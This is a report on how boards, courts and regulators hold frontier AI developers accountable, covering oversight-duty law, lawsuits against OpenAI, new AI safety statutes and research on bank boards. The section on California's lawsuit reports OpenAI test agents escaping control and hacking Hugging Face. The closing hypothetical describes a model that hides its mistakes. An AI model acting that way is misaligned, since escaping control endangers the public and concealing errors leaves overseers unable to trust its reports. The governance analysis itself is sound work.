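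The court applied the test to safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products killed three people in 2015. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it, and its minutes did not show that anyone had told the directors about earlier warning signs. The court let the suit continue, and a lower Delaware court later allowed a similar claim over aircraft safety at Boeing.

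A shareholder could argue that safety is just as central to a company building AI that it considers potentially catastrophic. But OpenAI has a safety committee that has delayed models, so its directors have made at least some effort, and the shareholder would probably have to show that the directors ignored warnings. The warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face seem to have reached OpenAI's staff but not its directors. If nobody told the directors, they could not have consciously ignored the warnings. This is a serious weakness in the *Caremark* rule, because directors may be safest from liability when their reporting system works badly, though not so badly that it looks like a pretence.

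Delaware judges also distinguish between letting a company break the law and letting it take a business risk. In 2022 one judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had used to enter customers' networks. The board's supervision of cybersecurity had been poor, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or knowingly let the company break the law. Until recently, few American laws dealt specifically with the safety of advanced models, so a board that approved reckless testing might have had the same defence. The new state laws on frontier AI weaken that defence, because a director who knows that the company is breaking its reporting duties and does nothing is much easier to sue.

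Senior executives can face these claims too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. An AI developer's head of product could therefore be liable for deliberately ignoring signs that a product is dangerous.

Shareholders with a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect board minutes and related papers for evidence before they sue, even if they own only one share. In 2025 Delaware limited this right mostly to formal board materials, but those are the records most likely to show whether directors discussed a safety problem. Anthropic's listing gave this right to thousands of new shareholders.

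Any money recovered in a suit on the company's behalf goes to the company. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million, but the families of the people who had died would have needed to bring their own claims to be compensated.

### Attorneys general and a charity's purpose

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing its purpose. They would have to show that its directors had misused charitable assets, abandoned the mission or broken the October 2025 commitments. "Benefits all of humanity" is a vague standard for a court to apply, and a director could argue that either a fast release or a slow one meets it. Attorneys general have no equivalent power over Meta or SpaceX, because neither company belongs to a charity.

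Members of the public can ask an attorney general to act but usually cannot force one to. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked California to investigate OpenAI and ensure that its charitable assets went to independent nonprofits. A coalition urged the state, in a statement from the Economic Security Project, to revisit its agreement with OpenAI before a share listing. Teri Olle, who directs the project's California branch, said OpenAI had shown "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status".

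California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his counterpart in Delaware have already accepted OpenAI's restructuring. If either now argued that the structure itself violates the charity's purpose, they would be challenging an agreement they negotiated. They could more easily argue that OpenAI has broken its promises.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose by suing in California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and he accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached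 and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars from the defendants, including Microsoft. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he also wanted Altman off the board and OpenAI's for-profit status removed. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

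The trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI opened in late April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*) and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that his lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase of the trial on separate antitrust claims.

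The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI's directors were faithful to the mission. The trial was also not about safety. Each side accused the other of caring too little about it, but the judge said existential risk was outside the scope of the case.

The time limit is an obstacle in such disputes because an organisation can drift from its purpose over many years without any single decision that obviously calls for a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more time, generally ten years, to sue over charitable assets. Musk had named Bonta in the case, but Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)) and later declined to join Musk's side. Musk owned a competitor, so it was difficult to see him as a neutral defender of the charity, but few people without a commercial interest could have afforded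 the case.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. He used California's laws on unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Under these laws, he has to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive, or that its testing unreasonably endangered the public. He does not have to prove that any director acted in bad faith.

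The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls while testing dangerous models without adequate ones, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

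Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

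At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, names Altman personally, unlike California's. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses him and the company of ignoring safety warnings. PPC Land (2026) lists the legal claims and the penalties Florida wants.

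| Lawsuit | Main claims | Individuals named | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | Breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment | Altman and Brockman | Damages, Altman's removal from the board, an end to for-profit status |
| Florida | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Altman | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits, court orders |
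| California | Unfair business practices, public nuisance | None | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, surrender of profits, orders to end the practices and the nuisance |

The size of California's penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents once for each defendant would bring the total to $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about five minutes, while counting a million misled users instead would bring it to $5 billion. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect. The orders to change how OpenAI tests models probably matter more than the penalties.

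None of the Foundation's outside directors is a defendant in any of these cases, though California's complaint includes 100 unnamed defendants, a common way to leave room for adding people later. Evidence from the lawsuit could still affect the directors. If documents show that somebody told the Safety and Security Committee about the escaping agents in May or June, OpenAI Group's shareholders might have the start of an oversight claim against any OpenAI Group director who knew.

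### What new rules ask of a company's leaders

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who inside a developer should be responsible. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In the code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) asked developers of the most capable models to divide responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from those models, across every level of the organisation.

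A company can meet this commitment by making a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing the risk. Much as Jonas Schuett proposed, the code divides the work below the board among the executives who run research or products, a separate executive (such as a chief risk officer) who monitors them, and internal auditors. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan has been both chief science officer and responsible scaling officer, so it might need another executive to do the monitoring.

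The AI Act's Code of Practice is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, but can show that it does in another way. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could demand information or order a model's recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The company would pay the fine, and a director who neglected the risk would pay nothing personally.

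California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes their "internal governance practices". The company decides whether those practices involve the board. But the law's whistleblower section requires large developers to give certain safety employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. This rule fits the *Caremark* test closely, because directors who receive a warning under it can't claim that they weren't told.

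The law also bars developers from punishing these employees for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not mention private evaluators such as METR. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 might therefore have had less protection under SB 53 for anything they told METR than for giving the attorney general the same information.

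New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature's original bill, passed in June 2025, required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, which lets companies decide who is responsible.

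Illinois was the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Directors could not safely ignore a critical audit, but the findings, like those of internal auditors, would have to reach them directly rather than through management's summary.

### People with no vote and no claim

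If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would have had no vote on the directors of the company that built the system. Before the disaster, a court would usually say they had no standing to sue, because nobody had harmed them yet. Afterwards, survivors could sue for negligence, but the company might be unable to pay.

Companies could narrow this gap without a new law. A Delaware public benefit corporation's charter can require it to publish its report on the public benefit and have an independent body assess it. The charter can also make it a breach of loyalty for directors to fail to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and the public benefit. This would expose directors to damages, so good candidates might refuse to serve, or might approve whatever their lawyers considered safest for them personally. Publication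 and independent assessment carry much less of that risk, so a developer that takes its mission seriously has little reason to avoid them.

Legislatures could also let outsiders sue. The model law behind many states' benefit corporation statutes already allows a company's charter to name people besides shareholders who may enforce its public purpose. An AI developer might name a university or a consumer group under such a law. But no organisation represents everyone AI might harm, and a rival could pay for lawsuits to slow a competitor. Giving attorneys general the power to sue instead would filter out weak claims, but they are politicians and might use it against companies they dislike.

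In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify. Such damages would give shareholders a financial reason to want more caution. But judges would have to estimate the cost of disasters that had not happened, and a catastrophe might occur without a smaller accident first.

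Governments could also make named executives answer to a regulator. Britain did this for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis. Its regulators can penalize a senior manager if a bank breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't have to prove bad faith or wait for shareholders to lose money. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 under related rules for trying to identify a whistleblower.

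Such penalties have been rare, and critics of personal liability warn that it can produce scapegoats and defensive paperwork. It could also discourage capable people from taking safety jobs if they would be held liable while someone else controlled the budget. A rule for AI developers should therefore make the chief executive responsible as well as the head of safety. Such a rule seems the most practical of these proposals because a regulator could act after a badly run test, before anyone was hurt. However, the regulator would face the same shortage of technical staff as an internal audit team.

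## Does the make-up of a board change what a company does?

Courts and regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, whereas a well-chosen board might prevent the harm. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in other industries for decades, but cause is hard to establish because companies choose their own directors. If struggling companies appoint independent directors to reassure investors, independent boards will be associated with poor results even when the new directors do a good job. The more convincing studies therefore use changes that a company did not choose, such as a new legal requirement or a merger between two other companies.

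### Independent directors

Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black compared more than 900 large American companies in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002). Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did not perform better afterwards.

Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas came closer to showing that a board's make-up affects company performance in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). They studied American companies that had to add outside directors under rules introduced after the Enron accounting scandal. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, such as those that many financial analysts followed. It got worse at companies where information was hard for outsiders to get. AI developers probably resemble the second group, because they keep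 much of their research secret and few outsiders could assess it anyway.

Both studies measured financial performance, not safety. The evidence on risk comes mostly from banks, and it conflicts. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) examines American banks around the 2007–2008 financial crisis. A 2010 version of the paper reported that banks with more independent boards had less volatile share prices before the crisis. But among 296 of the world's largest financial companies, those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. One possible reason is that independent directors had encouraged managers to take risks that shareholders wanted.

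### Risk officers and risk committees

Banks are a better comparison for AI developers than most companies, because a bank's failure also hurts people who don't own its shares. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 large American companies that owned banks, from 1995 to 2010. They scored each company's risk management on six measures, including whether the chief risk officer was one of its five best-paid executives and whether the board's risk committee met more often than average. They also measured tail risk, the average fall in the company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days.

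Banks with a score one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary gap between banks, had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. For an average bank, that would mean a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on a very bad day, instead of 4.7%.

Some of this may reflect a bank's attitude to risk and not the work of its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture. But a bank that became more cautious one year could have both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer as a result. Their further tests suggested this could not explain the whole result, though they acknowledged the two explanations are very hard to separate. They also found that the banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management afterwards more than other banks did, so a bad experience does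 not reliably lead to better oversight.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring banking companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks on either side of these thresholds, before and after the law. They found no evidence that a committee or a risk officer caused a bank to take less risk. They noted in a 2019 version that risk fell after the law passed, but the new requirements do not seem to be the reason. The finding is weaker for risk officers, because the study had too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to compare those just above it with those just below.

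These results are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk officer had, while Dodd-Frank only required banks to have one. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them had one by 2008, during the crisis. Share prices held up better in the crisis at banks whose risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. An AI developer could satisfy a similar rule by giving an existing manager a new title, and the bank evidence suggests this would achieve little.

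### Experts who took more risk

After the financial crisis, many people blamed bank directors for not understanding finance. Minton and colleagues tested this on American banks with more than $1 billion in assets, 193 to 322 a year from 2003 to 2008. They counted independent directors as financial experts if they had worked in finance, taught it or invested professionally. About a quarter of the banks had no such expert.

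Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the financial crisis and lost more during it. One standard deviation more expertise went with a further 5% drop in stock returns, compared with an average drop of 40%. Once Minton and colleagues accounted for property lending and other differences between the banks, the link disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger banks. They warned that banks that already favored risk might have recruited more experts. But the 2014 version of their paper found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted.

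Other researchers have reached different results. *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?* (Fernandes and Fich, 2009) studied 398 American banks and found that those with more experienced outside directors had better stock returns in the crisis and were less likely to fail. It measured years of banking experience, while Minton and colleagues also counted people such as accountants and finance professors. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009 and found that more expertise went with more risk and no better performance. All three studies rely on correlations, so the question is still open.

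If expertise did lead banks to take more risk, the likely reason is that expert directors understood how shareholders could benefit. Governments insure bank deposits and may rescue a large bank that fails, so shareholders keep the profits of a gamble while other people bear part of the losses. A director who works for shareholders may therefore reasonably favour the gamble. An AI researcher with a large shareholding might likewise use technical knowledge to argue that the company can get away with releasing a dangerous model.

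### Political connections

*Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2009) studied directors with political ties at large American companies in the S&P 500. When a company nominated such a director, its share price rose by more than the market's movements would predict. PLANSPONSOR reported that this happened whether or not the person knew anything about the industry, so investors seem to have valued the connections themselves.

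A nomination may coincide with other good news, so Goldman and colleagues also studied the 2000 presidential election, whose outcome companies did not control. According to Marketplace's *Political ties boost bottom lines* (2008), companies with former Republican lawmakers on their boards gained 4% in value on average when the Supreme Court decided the election in George W. Bush's favor, and government contractors gained more. Companies with Democrats on their boards lost value.

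These are investors' expectations, which can be wrong. A later paper, *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen’s Favoritism for Friends’ Firms*, argued that a company may even lose the benefits of its connection to a politician when that politician reaches higher office, where the public watches more closely. None of this research shows that connected directors supervise managers better. An AI developer's share price might rise when a former senator joins the board, but that would be very weak evidence about safety.

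### Directors with too little time

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, followed 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors sat on three or more boards, which was true of 21% of the companies. Return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns) was 0.24 percentage points lower at companies with busy boards, a difference they did not consider large.

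They also found that boards with mostly outside directors were more likely than boards of the company's own managers to remove a chief executive for poor results, but only if most of the outside directors were not busy.

Earlier researchers had found no link between the average number of board seats per director and company performance. Fich and Shivdasani also found none when they used averages, but they argued that averages are misleading. At the casino company MGM Grand, for example, three outside directors averaged nearly four seats each only because one of them sat on eight boards.

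Companies might still choose busy directors for reasons that also affect profits. Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, largely avoided this problem by using mergers. When one company buys another, the acquired company's directors usually lose their seats. Hauser studied the other companies where those directors still served, which were not involved in the merger. Losing one outside seat went with a rise of about 0.3% in return on assets, or nearly $6 million in operating income at the median company. The gains were largest when the lost seat was far away, which suggests that they came from directors having more time. The directors also became more likely to join committees. Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the analysis on a longer sample and confirmed the result.

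Working chief executives and finance chiefs may be an exception. *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research which found that companies gained less when the director with a lighter load was running another company, probably because that director spent the extra time on the main job. This is a concern for AI developers whose outside directors also run banks or drug companies.

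### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

Boeing's directors at the time of the 737 MAX crashes included a retired admiral, a former White House chief of staff and a former US trade representative. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Shareholders sued, and in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn described a board that did not discuss safety regularly and had no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers saw warning signs about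 the MAX but did not pass them on to the directors.

The shareholders accused Boeing's directors of failing to set up a way to oversee safety before the Lion Air crash and then ignoring the crash as a warning, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The shareholders alleged that the board treated the crash largely as a public relations problem while the MAX kept flying.

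Judge Zurn let the oversight claims against Boeing's directors go ahead but dismissed those against its officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true. The case then settled, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

The Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reported that the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) puts the cost of the crashes to the company at $22.5 billion, so the payment covered about 1% of it. Boeing also agreed that at least three directors must know about aviation, engineering or product safety, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser,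 one of the law firms that sued. The same page says the chief safety officer must report to a board safety committee, which Boeing had created after the second crash.

These changes were sensible but did not reach every part of the company. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. Nobody died. Boeing had no record of the work, so even a well-informed safety committee could not have found the problem by reading reports. The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in apparently never reached OpenAI's committee either.

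### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its devices could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Investors put in more than $700 million and valued the company at about $9 billion in 2014. Its directors by then included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry, and retired Marine general James Mattis. Another director, former senator Bill Frist, had been a heart surgeon, but none of the outside directors specialised in laboratory blood testing.

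The devices could run only a few tests, and not reliably. Theranos did most of its testing on machines made by other companies. John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal* exposed this in October 2015.

In *Bad Blood* (2018), Carreyrou describes an earlier chance to stop Holmes. In 2008, two executives warned a director that the company's revenue forecasts were exaggerated. The board, which then had different members, decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she changed the directors' minds in a meeting of about two hours. She then got rid of the two executives. By the end of 2013 she had given her own shares 100 votes each, giving her 99.7% of the vote.

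One of the statesmen, George Shultz, received a direct warning from his grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos. Tyler told him in 2014 that the company was ignoring failed quality checks, but Shultz believed Holmes. He had no laboratory experience to help him judge her assurances, and none of the outside directors was a blood-testing specialist he could ask. Even if he had believed his grandson, he could not have outvoted Holmes.

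Mattis, who had invested about $85,000 of his own money, later testified that he had believed Theranos was using its own devices. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. She had lied to the directors, so she might also have fooled a better-qualified board for a time. But a specialist would probably have asked to see the devices tested against ordinary laboratory machines.

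The Theranos and Boeing cases help show what a distinguished director could not do without information or votes. They cannot show how often boards of eminent people fail, because the cases are famous only because the companies failed. Plenty of other companies have had generals as directors without a disaster.

### How far this applies to AI

Most of these studies measured profits or share prices. An AI developer could do well on both while exposing the public to a growing danger. Ellul and Yerramilli's tail-risk measure comes closest to capturing disasters, but it includes only losses to a bank's own shareholders.

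There are also too few frontier developers to study in the same way. A researcher can compare 72 banks over 16 years and allow for their size, capital and lending, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX differ in almost everything, including who elects their directors. If one of them had fewer accidents, researchers could not use statistics to tell whether its board was responsible. Banks also went through a crisis that revealed which of them had taken too much risk, while a comparable test in AI might be a catastrophe.

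Suitable experts are scarcer too. Many banks had no finance professional among their independent directors, and independent AI specialists are much harder to find.

The findings about time and authority probably carry over best from banks to AI developers. In either industry, a director with no time to read a safety report will miss its gaps, and a risk officer without authority will lose arguments. The findings about expertise and independence are harder to apply, because the effects of both depend on whose interests the directors serve.

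### Five questions about a new appointment

The evidence suggests asking five questions when an AI developer announces a new director:

- Who can remove this person? Holmes could have replaced any director who opposed her.
- What may the person vote on? An adviser can be ignored, and even a director may have no vote on a model's release.
- What information reaches the person without passing through senior managers? At Boeing, managers decided what the board heard about safety.
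- How much time does the person have? Overcommitted directors were less likely to remove a failing chief executive.
- What does the person stand to gain or lose? A bank's experts may have favoured risks that paid off for shareholders.

Halden AI is an invented developer whose founder is also chief executive and holds 60% of the votes. Halden appoints Ruth Calder, the head of a large insurance company, as an independent director and chair of its new safety committee. The announcement stresses her 30 years of experience in managing risk.

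| Question | Calder's terms |
|---|---|
| Removal | The founder can remove her at any time without giving a reason |
| Votes | Her committee can delay a release, but the full board can overrule it |
| Information | Executives prepare every briefing, and the committee has no staff |
| Time | About 10 hours a month, alongside her main job and another board |
| Gain or loss | She receives $2 million in Halden shares |

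Suppose that two weeks before a planned launch, Halden's testers find that the new model sometimes hides its mistakes. The briefing describes this as "minor reliability issues" on page 40. Calder has 10 hours that month for everything Halden sends her, about half the time directors usually spend on a board, so she may well not ask what the phrase means. If she does ask and votes for a delay, the founder can persuade the other directors to overrule her, or replace her. A delay could also reduce the value of her shares. Despite her experience, she is unlikely to stop the launch.

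Halden could improve most of this and still choose Calder. It could pay her in cash, give the committee two technical staff of its own, and let the head of safety speak to her without the chief executive present. She could give up her other board seat. With these changes, she would probably learn about the fault in time and could threaten to resign publicly if the founder insisted on the launch.

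She would still need protection from dismissal to block a release. Halden could let an outside body that owns no shares appoint the members of the safety committee, and make the committee's decisions on releases final. The staff and the cash fee might cost a few million dollars a year, which is little for a frontier developer. The founder is most likely to refuse the outside body, because it would take away the founder's final say on releases.
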